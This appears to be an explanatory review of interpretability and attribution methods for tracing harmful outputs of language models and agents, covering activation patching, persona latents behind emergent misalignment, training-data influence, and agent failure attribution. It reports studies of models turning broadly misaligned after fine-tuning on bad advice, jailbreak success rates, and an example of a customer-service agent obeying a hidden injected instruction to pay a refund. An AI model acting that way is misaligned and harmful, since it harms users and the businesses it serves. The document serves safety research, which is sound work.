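| Completing a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Completing a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

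Agreement between the two directions is weak evidence that a model is simple, since it may only mean that the prompts were close together.

Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any part in 99 of 129 such models. Tests on these models can therefore miss problems caused by interaction, and a method that does well on them may still fail on a real language model.

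### Backup, context-specific and harmful heads

The clearest examples come from testing GPT-2 small on naming the recipient in a sentence. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model should predict "Mary". The outcome is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The baseline sentence has three different names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

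| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the recipient's name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the recipient's name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

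Adding L9H9's output to the baseline run has a larger effect than adding any other head's, so it ranks first of the 144 heads by pure indirect effect. Removing it from the treated run makes little difference, and it ranks twelfth by total indirect effect. The gap is wider for L9H6, which ranks second by pure indirect effect and 142nd by total indirect effect, because corrupting it in the treated run improves the model's answers.

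Backup heads can do much the same job as the main heads. Four of them rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect, so someone who only corrupts heads one at a time could easily miss them.

But a negative interaction doesn't prove that a head takes over when another fails. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads together, three of these four backups mattered about as much as before. Two other heads changed much more. The total indirect effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it switched from hurting the answer to helping it. Both had shown little interaction when the researchers tested them alone, so an investigator has to remove the main heads to find which heads replace them.

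Context-specific heads, such as L5H5, matter only when other parts of the model are in the right state. Nine heads help the model detect that a name appears twice. All nine rank in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only L5H5 ranks in the top 26 by pure indirect effect, at 19th. The baseline sentence has no repeated name, so adding a signal about a repeated name has almost no effect.

In this paper, "harmful" describes heads that hurt performance on the task, not heads that produce dangerous content. L10H7 pushes the model towards the wrong name, but this effect also depends on other heads. It halves when the researchers remove one of the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. When they remove the main name-copying heads, L10H7 starts to improve performance.

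An investigator in the chest-pain case might find a part like L9H9, which can bring back much of the dangerous advice in a baseline run, although disabling it hardly matters. A company that wants to stop the harm by disabling a single part should rank parts by total indirect effect. An investigator looking for parts that can produce the harm without the rest of the treated run should use the pure indirect effect.

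### Removing more heads can do less damage

Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the recipient task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with their baseline values, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all 144 heads replaced than with just the 26 on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

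The other 118 heads explain this. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help in that case, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted, so there they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. Adding the separate effects of the two groups would predict a fall of 6.19, but the actual fall is 2.52 smaller because the groups interact.

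Testing components one at a time can also underestimate their combined effect. In the task about years, corrupting one early block of neurons lowers the outcome by 0.374 and corrupting the next lowers it by 0.517, but corrupting both lowers it by 1.107. This is more than the sum of the separate effects because each block partly makes up for the loss of the other.

The exact formula for a group of n parts has an interaction term for every subset of two or more parts, which makes 2ⁿ − n − 1 terms. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million, too many to measure, so an investigator who plans to disable a group should test it as a whole instead of adding up individual scores.

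### Does the residual stream create a recanting witness?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also argue that the residual stream gives every mediator a recanting witness, like inflammation in the smoking example. The stream just before a head affects the outcome both through the head and around it. To produce Y(1, M(0)), the stream must have its baseline value on the path through the head and its treated value on the path around it. They present this as a reason to doubt that patching isolates one part's contribution.

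The stream has this structure, but a patched run can still produce Y(1, M(0)) because the investigator can evaluate the stream once under each prompt. The paper's own proof shows that restoring a part gives the effect along the paths through it, with the bypass held at baseline. The witness is a problem only for someone who has only ordinary runs, such as logs of past conversations.

Patching measures both indirect effects correctly, and they differ because the model combines its parts nonlinearly. The recanting witness doesn't explain this interaction either. The first version of the cigarette example had no recanting witness, yet nicotine and the other ingredients interacted. If a network's later layers only added up their inputs, every head would still have a bypass, but there would be no interaction.

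*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also objects that patching supports claims about interventions, but not claims about what one particular output would have been, since those require a model of the hidden variables behind it. This seems too strict for next-token scores, because the weights already provide the model and nothing random affects the scores for a fixed prompt. For a whole answer, the objection is right unless the investigator also replays the original sampling noise.

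### Harmful requests and late layers

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah applied patching to harmful requests. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed in only a few words. For example, they paired a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one on making a book. They tested six open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

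They ran each model on the harmful prompt and replaced some of its activations with those from the harmless prompt. The outcome was a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities, found by adding up the absolute differences:

effect = distance(harmful run, harmless run) − distance(patched run, harmless run)

A positive effect means that the patch moved the model's predictions towards those for the harmless prompt. The largest possible value is 2.

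Late blocks of neurons, called MLP blocks, had positive effects of about 0.15 in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen 2.5 3B, but only about 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most attention blocks had effects near zero, and patching the final layer had a negative effect. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful content comes mainly from late MLP blocks.

The distance is weak evidence for this because it doesn't show what changed. A model with safety training may refuse to explain how to make a bomb but agree to write about a book. Moving its predictions towards the harmless run could then make it give the bomb instructions, so a positive effect would identify a part that contributes to refusal. If the model agrees to both requests, its answers may begin with the same words, and a measure based on the next token would miss the harm that follows.

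The bomb and book example is inconclusive. Before patching, the most likely next token in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was "calor". Patching late layers changed it to "shelter" or to a full stop and a line break. Ganguli and Moraffah take the change as a sign that the model had bypassed its safeguards, but none of these tokens looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

The paired prompts also differ in topic, so parts of the model that produce words about bombs or books would have an effect whether or not the request was harmful. Repeating the experiment with two harmless topics, such as books and cakes, would show how much of the effect comes from the topic alone.

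The results for whole layers are puzzling too. The paper describes replacing all the hidden states at a layer, but the reported effects vary between layers and turn negative at the end. If the researchers replaced the full residual stream at every token, the later layers would receive exactly what they received in the harmless run, and the output would match that run whichever layer was patched. The patches may have replaced less than the whole stream, or the two prompts may not have lined up token by token.

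At the finest level, no small group of neurons had a significant effect. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that a sparse set of neurons controls the harm. But the result would be the same if many neurons contributed to the harm or could replace one another.

They also patched in only one direction, from the harmless run into the harmful one. This resembles measuring the total indirect effect, so they could have missed parts whose role other parts can take over. They also can't tell whether the late blocks' activations from the harmful run would produce harm if patched into a harmless run. They tried to repair the models by steering the three layers with the largest effects, which improved the models' defence by about 4%. Showing that the choice of layers mattered would require a comparison with steering three other layers.

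*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) studies models that judge the safety of text and images. It patches states from safe runs into unsafe ones and vice versa, replacing between 25% and 100% of each state. According to the paper, a successful patch shows that these states can influence the verdict, but proving them necessary would require further interventions. One reason for caution is that replacing an unsafe state with a safe one removes the first and inserts the second at the same time, and the inserted state might decide the verdict regardless of what it replaced. Patching in states from a third, unrelated prompt could help separate the effect of removal from the effect of insertion.

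### States that no prompt produces

A patched run combines activations from two different prompts in a way that perhaps no single prompt could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural states are the points inside or on a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside it. They found that three common kinds of intervention also moved the states of real models away from their natural range.

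This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But a patch can also produce the expected result through a route that the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which inputs of class A activate the first or second of three units, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B makes the network output "A". For one of the two B inputs, that output comes entirely from the third unit, so the patch's success doesn't show that the network normally uses this difference to tell the classes apart.

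A patch can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces the answer "A" in some contexts and a third answer, "C", in others that would not produce "C" without the patch.

Activations are arguably much easier to set than hypertension. Doctors can lower blood pressure with different drugs, a change of diet or surgery, and each might affect the heart differently, so "the outcome if blood pressure were m" is ambiguous. Robins and colleagues designed their theory so that nobody would have to set the mediator. In a network, the later layers receive only numbers, and how those numbers were produced doesn't matter. The outcome of setting M to m is therefore well defined, and anyone with the weights can check it.

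This reply shows what the edited model does, but not how the unedited model produced the harmful answer. Knowing what the edited model does is enough if the company plans to use the patch as a repair. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly says that a patch is a real causal manipulation, but that its success doesn't necessarily confirm an explanation of the original computation.

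*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute about patches that succeed through a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common it is in practice. The paper offers test cases in which the misleading interventions are known, so that researchers can measure how well different methods detect them.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training an intervention to keep patched states close to natural ones. In an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007, while the intervention still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. They stress that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

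In the chest-pain case, an investigator could patch from several neutral lines instead of one and see whether the result holds. The investigator could also look for later parts of the model that are active in the patched run but not in either ordinary run, since these may belong to a route the model doesn't normally use. If the company wants to keep the patch as a repair, it should test the patched model on many other kinds of question, because the patch could make answers about chest pain safe and still change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

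## Following one misbehaviour from training data through activations to output

To test whether training data caused a harmful output by changing particular parts of a model, researchers have to vary the data and the internals in the same experiment. Retraining without a batch of data shows only whether the batch matters, and patching shows only which parts of the finished model matter. Researchers have come closest to the combined test with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from a narrow area makes a model misbehave broadly.

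### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that describes the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a very large set. Researchers call these directions latents. For activations h, the encoder gives each latent k a strength z_k, which is zero for most latents. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction d_k and adds up the results:

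h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Training makes this sum match h as closely as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents and uses 64 of them for each token. The latents come without labels, so researchers work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

Researchers test what a latent does by steering the model, adding a multiple of d_k to the activations at every token. A positive multiple turns the latent up and a negative one turns it down. Patching inserts a value from a real run, whereas in steering the researcher chooses the strength, which may exceed anything the model normally produces.

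### The toxic persona latent

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how OpenAI's researchers searched for latents that control the misbehaviour:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
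3. For each of these, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.

The latent with the strongest effect was number 10 in the ranking. It responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters and, in chats, to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. The researchers call it the toxic persona latent. Several of the other leading latents represent sarcasm.

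Turning up the toxic persona latent raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0% to 57%, compared with scores of 56% to 71% for eight models fine-tuned on bad advice. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), turning the latent down in fine-tuned models removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, but noticeably less of the misalignment caused by bad legal information.

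Steering with the latent also failed to reproduce an important part of the behaviour, the factual errors. On a separate test of factual accuracy, the steered model gave no wrong answers, while models fine-tuned on bad health advice answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. Someone investigating the chest-pain answer should therefore check whether the model has become malicious or has only learned false medical information.

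The researchers also tested why training on bad advice would turn this latent up. They steered the original model towards it and measured how well the model then predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good ones. Strengthening the latent is therefore one way training can reduce the model's loss on bad advice.

The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Even mild misalignment required 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A rise in the latent's activity is therefore a useful warning, but a small rise doesn't guarantee visible harm. Misaligned answers can also appear with little activity in the latent, as happened when fine-tuning on some human-written datasets made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and occasionally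 misaligned.

### Estimating what a latent did in one answer

A latent can become more active after fine-tuning without affecting the harmful output. For example, medical training might make a latent for medical vocabulary more active. Comparing activations also requires a second, well-behaved model.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that avoids both problems. It estimates how much less likely a particular answer would become if one latent returned to its average level. Running the model again for each of two million latents would cost too much, so the method uses the slope of the loss:

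effect of latent i ≈ −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

Here a stands for the activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many other prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the latent, and the second measures how far the latent is above its average. If the first factor is −0.5 and the second is 2, returning the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1. When the loss is summed over the whole answer, that increase makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

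This approximates a total indirect effect, with the average activation as the baseline. It assumes the slope stays the same between a latent's average and actual activations, and it misses interactions between latents because it treats them one at a time.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated the difference between each latent's scores for a bad answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the top 100 latents ranked by this difference included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 ranked by change in activation.

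The same latent came first in both cases. Its associated words include "outrage" and "screaming", and the researchers call it "provocative". Turning it up in a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 points and undesirable validation by 40. An investigator who found this latent active would still not know why one model became malicious and the other too agreeable.

### Latents that restore good behaviour

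OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many are associated with explanations, advice or answers to questions. The latent that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Turning this latent back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of the answers were incoherent.

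Yet turning down many of the latents that were best at restoring good behaviour produced only limited misalignment in the original GPT-4o. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the persona latents drive it.

If so, losing the protection matters only when something else is pushing the model to misbehave, which is a positive interaction like the one in Case A. But the result may instead reflect the strength of the steering. The researchers added a fixed amount, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, which may have pushed a latent above its normal level and reduced the misbehaviour whatever its cause. Restoring each latent to its exact value before fine-tuning would better test whether its loss contributed to the harm.

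### Tracing a direction back to training examples

An investigator who has found a suspicious direction will want to know which training examples strengthened it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapt influence functions for this purpose. Instead of measuring an example's effect on one harmful answer's wording, they measure its effect on the activation along a chosen direction v:

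influence of example m on v = −∇f_v(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m), where f_v = v · a

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula, except that f_v replaces the behaviour φ. (The paper omits the minus sign.) The direction can be a latent, but most of the experiments used persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as "evil" or sycophancy.

One test answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

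To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues then built four datasets from political opinions, code, medical advice and school maths, each half harmful and half harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and trained again. An AI judge scored how evil or sycophantic the models' answers were.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in Qwen, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on all of them. With the code dataset, the evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

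The task is easier with these datasets than in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where every example was bad. A method can do well just by separating the harmful half from the harmless half, even if it is poor at ranking the harmful examples against each other.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster approximations:

- Projection difference: v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]. This measures how much further the training answer lies along v than what the model would have written anyway.
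- Vector filter: v · a(training answer). This leaves out the comparison, so it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the two slowest methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian. The vector filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed on the maths mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers.

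The vector filter did best on a collection of real conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

The rankings estimate how the data affect the direction, and retraining shows how the data affect behaviour. But an example could strengthen the direction and cause the harm through some other change in the model. To test whether the harm depends on the direction, someone has to train on the harmful data while preventing the direction from changing.

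### Crossing the data with the latent

The full experiment has four arms, with harmful or benign data and with the latent left free or held down. Researchers have tried three ways of controlling a latent or direction during fine-tuning:

- Penalty: add a cost to the training loss whenever a chosen latent rises above its level in the original model.
- Projection: delete the part of the activations that lies along the direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, does this for directions that researchers have judged undesirable.
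- Preventative steering: add the direction during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. If bad advice is easier to predict with the direction turned up, supplying it from outside leaves training with less reason to build it into the weights.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty. They found 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with this loss:

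total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, z_k − original z_k)²

The sum shown covers latents that rise with misalignment, and a mirrored term covers those that fall. With no penalty (λ = 0), 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A strong penalty cut this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one largely avoided that side effect and still cut misalignment from 38% to 3%. Penalising random latents didn't achieve the same reduction.

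Projection gives similar results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in both models tested. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning left no broad misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left a rate of 27.5%. The persona directions overlapped with one for ordinary assistant behaviour, but taking out the overlap did not change the result. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced broad misalignment.

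The benign arms are needed because suppressing a latent could change behaviour whatever the training data. Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) reports all four arms for Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on medical data with or without mistakes, and with or without steering. Steering suppressed the traits that the mistaken data would otherwise have caused. With correct data, the evil score was close to zero with or without steering, but steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero.

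| Fine-tuning data | Latents or direction free | Latents or direction controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% misaligned (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | 2.8% misaligned (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) |
| Benign | Evil score near 0 (Chen and Arditi) | Evil score near 0 (Chen and Arditi) |

The rows come from different models, measures and methods, so they can't be used to calculate an exact interaction. Still, the pattern suggests that most of the broad harm from bad data depends on these latents being free to change.

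The benign data also need to match the harmful data in other respects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Its models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of that effect came from differences in response length.

### What holding a latent measures

If an investigator holds the latent at the same value with both datasets, the remaining difference in harm is the controlled direct effect of the data, which is the harm the data still cause when the latent can't change. Subtracting this from the total effect gives the harm that holding the latent prevents. That amount may differ from the indirect effect because it can include an interaction between the data and the value chosen for the latent.

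The real experiments only approximate this. Projection comes closest because it fixes the activation along a direction at zero. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty compares each latent with its value in the original model on the same text. That value is closer to M(0) than zero is, but the penalty applies only during training. Preventative steering doesn't fix the activation along the direction at any value.

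A separable effect would require splitting the training data into two components, one that changes only the latent and one that teaches the model everything else in the harmful examples without changing the latent.

The contents of the first component are hard to imagine. Stories about villains might strengthen the toxic persona latent, but they would also teach vocabulary, style and plots. Inoculation prompts come closer to producing the second component, but they can become triggers, so they change more than the latent.

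Intervening on a direction has side effects too. In a separate experiment, Chen and Arditi taught a model 1,000 new facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering strong enough to remove the extra hallucination reduced the accuracy to 79%. The direction apparently also helped the model learn the new facts.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found a larger side effect. They steered three models against hallucination while fine-tuning them on hallucinated answers. At the highest strength, at least 70% hallucination remained in every model, but the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A fall in harmful answers would therefore be poor evidence that hallucination was a step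 in causing the harm. They ran each setting only once and steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer.

### How much of the harm takes this route

There is strong evidence that persona latents are a route from training data to broad misalignment in short fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these latents, turning them up causes misalignment, and keeping them down during training prevents most of it. The same latents also seem to be involved across subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the latents they had found with financial advice when fine-tuning on six other datasets, and reduced misalignment by an average of 93%.

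Misalignment can also arise by other routes. When they trained for more than one pass through the data, it gradually returned despite the penalty. It also returned when they froze all the later layers, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty. It disappeared again when they restored the original model's activations at the penalised layer while the fine-tuned model wrote its answer. The signal was therefore still passing through that layer, but along directions that the 20 latents didn't cover.

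They then found new latents there that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. By the earlier definition, the first 20 latents were necessary for the harm after one pass through the data, but not after longer training. If blocking a latent has no effect on a heavily trained model, that latent may still have played a part earlier in training.

Some harm may also remain hidden behind contextual triggers, as it can after inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* did not test preventative steering for this problem.

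The narrow harm seems to arise through a different mechanism. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models still gave bad financial advice even when the penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment. If the bad batch consists of medical advice, holding the persona latents down might therefore leave the dangerous chest-pain answer unchanged. If the batch consists of career advice, the persona latents are a more likely cause. The developer could test this by training all four arms with several seeds, keeping the suspect line in the prompt, and scoring the chest-pain answers separately from answers on other subjects.

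## Judging an attribution made for a deployed model

Only the developer can run those four arms on the data it actually used. Most people who hear that a component caused a harmful output have less access, as do many who make such claims. In the chest-pain case, the company running the assistant might blame the bad batch, while a user might blame a system prompt they have never seen. Before weighing either claim, it helps to know what the company and the user were each able to change.

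### What each kind of access allows

A user with only the chat interface can change the message. They can send the original question 100 times and a calmer version 100 times, each in a new conversation with memory switched off, and count the dangerous answers. That supports a claim about how the wording affects the current product, but not about the system prompt or the training data, which the user can't change. The user could also ask the assistant why it gave a dangerous answer, but that changes no component, and the reply is only more generated text.

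A customer with fine-tuning access can supply training data, write a system prompt and question the resulting model. If the suspected causes are a batch of the customer's own data and a line in their own prompt, they can test the model with both, with each alone and with neither. This shows whether each component is necessary or sufficient for the harmful output, but the result applies to what the customer added to this provider's model. All four tests start from the same original model, so the customer can't tell whether something in its earlier training made the batch dangerous. The provider may also choose the random seed or filter the uploaded examples without telling the customer.

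Someone who holds the weights can also patch activations and replay an answer with its original sampling noise, if somebody recorded that noise. They can then establish which internal parts are necessary or sufficient for the harmful output in this model, and whether one answer depended on the suspect line, but not how training produced the weights. Fine-tuning a copy on bad medical advice might reproduce the harm, but this would show only that such data can cause it, not that the developer's data did. A downloaded model may also lack the filter and system prompt of the product that gave the answer.

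The developer can do all of this and also retrain without the batch, so usually only the developer can support a claim about training data. But if the suspect data were part of the original training, even the developer may have the budget for only one new run, which isn't enough to separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed. Outsiders then have to trust the result unless the developer lets someone else run some of the arms.

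### When nobody can repeat the original run

Providers update their models, sometimes without notice. Suppose a user tests the urgent wording on Monday and the calm wording on Wednesday, and the provider installs a new model on Tuesday. If the old model gives dangerous answers 30% of the time and the new one 10%, regardless of wording, urgency will seem to add 20 percentage points. Alternating between the two wordings avoids this mistake because the update then affects both equally.

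Alternating doesn't help investigate a version that is no longer available. After OpenAI withdrew the update that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, people outside the company could no longer test it. An investigator who has only the current model can describe how it behaves, but should avoid presenting that behavior as the cause of an earlier version's answer.

Missing logs cause a different problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs of AI agent systems, with a record of everything each agent received as well as everything it produced. They then had an AI investigator name the step where each failure originated:

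| What the investigator had | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 19% |
| The complete record | 30% |
| The complete record and the ability to rerun the system | 33% |

Recording the inputs helped attribution more than being able to rerun the system did. An earlier collection of 184 failures contained only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. For the chest-pain answer, a useful log would include the full system prompt, any web pages or tool results the assistant read, the exact model version, the sampling settings and the random numbers.

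Even a complete log may not be enough to reproduce an answer from a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report a small test of this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They sent a hosted model the same requests with the same seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 replies. The hosted service may have ignored the seed.

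Shah (2026) describes a more basic reason in *Causal Agent Replay*. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change a total. Hosted services process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect that order. The answer can therefore vary even when the user sets sampling randomness to zero. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replayed exactly.

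Agents add further sources of randomness, such as tools that sometimes fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script in place of the agent, then saved and restored the state of a simulated environment at 24 points. The restored files matched the originals byte for byte. When tools failed 5% of the time, the five copies restored from each point always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points. When tools failed 20% of the time, they differed at 20 of the 24.

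The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed every difference from the original run. An investigator should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run, since replays can agree with each other because they share the same error. Comparing only final results would also have missed the problem, because the script retried until it succeeded and the final grade never changed.

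An agent's mistake can affect its later actions through what the agent sees in its history and through changes to the state of the world. Suppose an agent deletes a patient's allergy record by mistake and later recommends the wrong drug. An investigator could edit the mistake out of the transcript, but the record would still be missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this edit measures a controlled direct effect, the effect of what the agent sees with the state of the world held fixed. To find the mistake's total effect, the investigator has to go back to a point before the deletion.

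When investigators can't replay a run exactly, they can rerun each arm with fresh randomness, as Chidichimo did, and report a rate instead of a conclusion about the particular answer.

### Finding the responsible step in an agent system

An agent may take dozens of steps before it does something harmful, and several agents may share the work. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of the right answer, which tests whether a single step was necessary for the failure. An error is decisive if correcting that step, keeping everything before it and rerunning everything after it makes the task succeed. The earliest decisive error counts as the root cause.

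Accuracy depends heavily on the test. Who&When, the first benchmark for the task, contains 184 failed runs that people labelled by hand. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its creators made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error, so they know the answer. Jin and colleagues report these rates of naming the correct step:

| Method | Who&When, automatically designed systems | Who&When, hand-designed systems | *Who&When Pro* |
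|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

ReCast is a small network that reads a language model's activations while that model processes the transcript. It scored 91% after training on other failures from the same collection, and injected errors may be easier to spot than those agents make themselves. On the hand-labelled runs, the best method in the comparison is wrong more than half the time.

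A sophisticated judge may also be relying on simple signals. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports results for a method that looks only for error messages, retries, repetition and drift away from the task. The method identified the correct step in 17.2% of the hand-designed runs, the same as GPT-4o. However, there were only 58 such runs, and GPT-4o did much better on the automatically designed systems, at 30.2% against 12.7%.

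Attributions are hard to judge partly because people disagree about the right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code. Language models that gave several answers often found the same alternatives as the experts. The paper concludes that earlier tests underrated the models because they accepted only one answer.

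Definitions of responsibility also differ. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker. Under the definition Jin and colleagues use, the agent that invented the fact is responsible, because correcting the earlier step would also have prevented the failure. Reruns can show that either correction rescues the task, but not which agent was responsible.

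Most published attributions don't come from reruns. ReCast and the language-model judges predict from the transcript which step a rerun would identify. *AgenTracer* uses reruns and injected errors to label its training data, but the tool it trains also works from transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper, and the other found three, that restored a working state from the middle of a run and continued the same agent from there. Several methods change a step and rerun what follows, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely an unedited replay matched the original.

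Shah's method reruns an agent to find the step where it decided on a harmful action. In the main example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, pays it out and then sends the customer a friendly message. The harmful action is the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. The method resamples one step from the same model, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times to see how often the refund still happens.

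Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless first step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome.

The method identified the planted step in a small artificial model, and when two steps were jointly responsible in another, it gave them nearly equal Shapley shares. Shah hasn't validated it on real failures, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects. It also misses the influence of a hidden instruction that the agent obeys every time, because redrawing the agent's decisions would change nothing. The investigator would have to edit the message instead, which Shah's tool also allows.

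### Several explanations can pass the same test

An investigator with access to the model's weights might show that a small group of neurons is enough to reproduce a harmful output, but a different group might also be enough.

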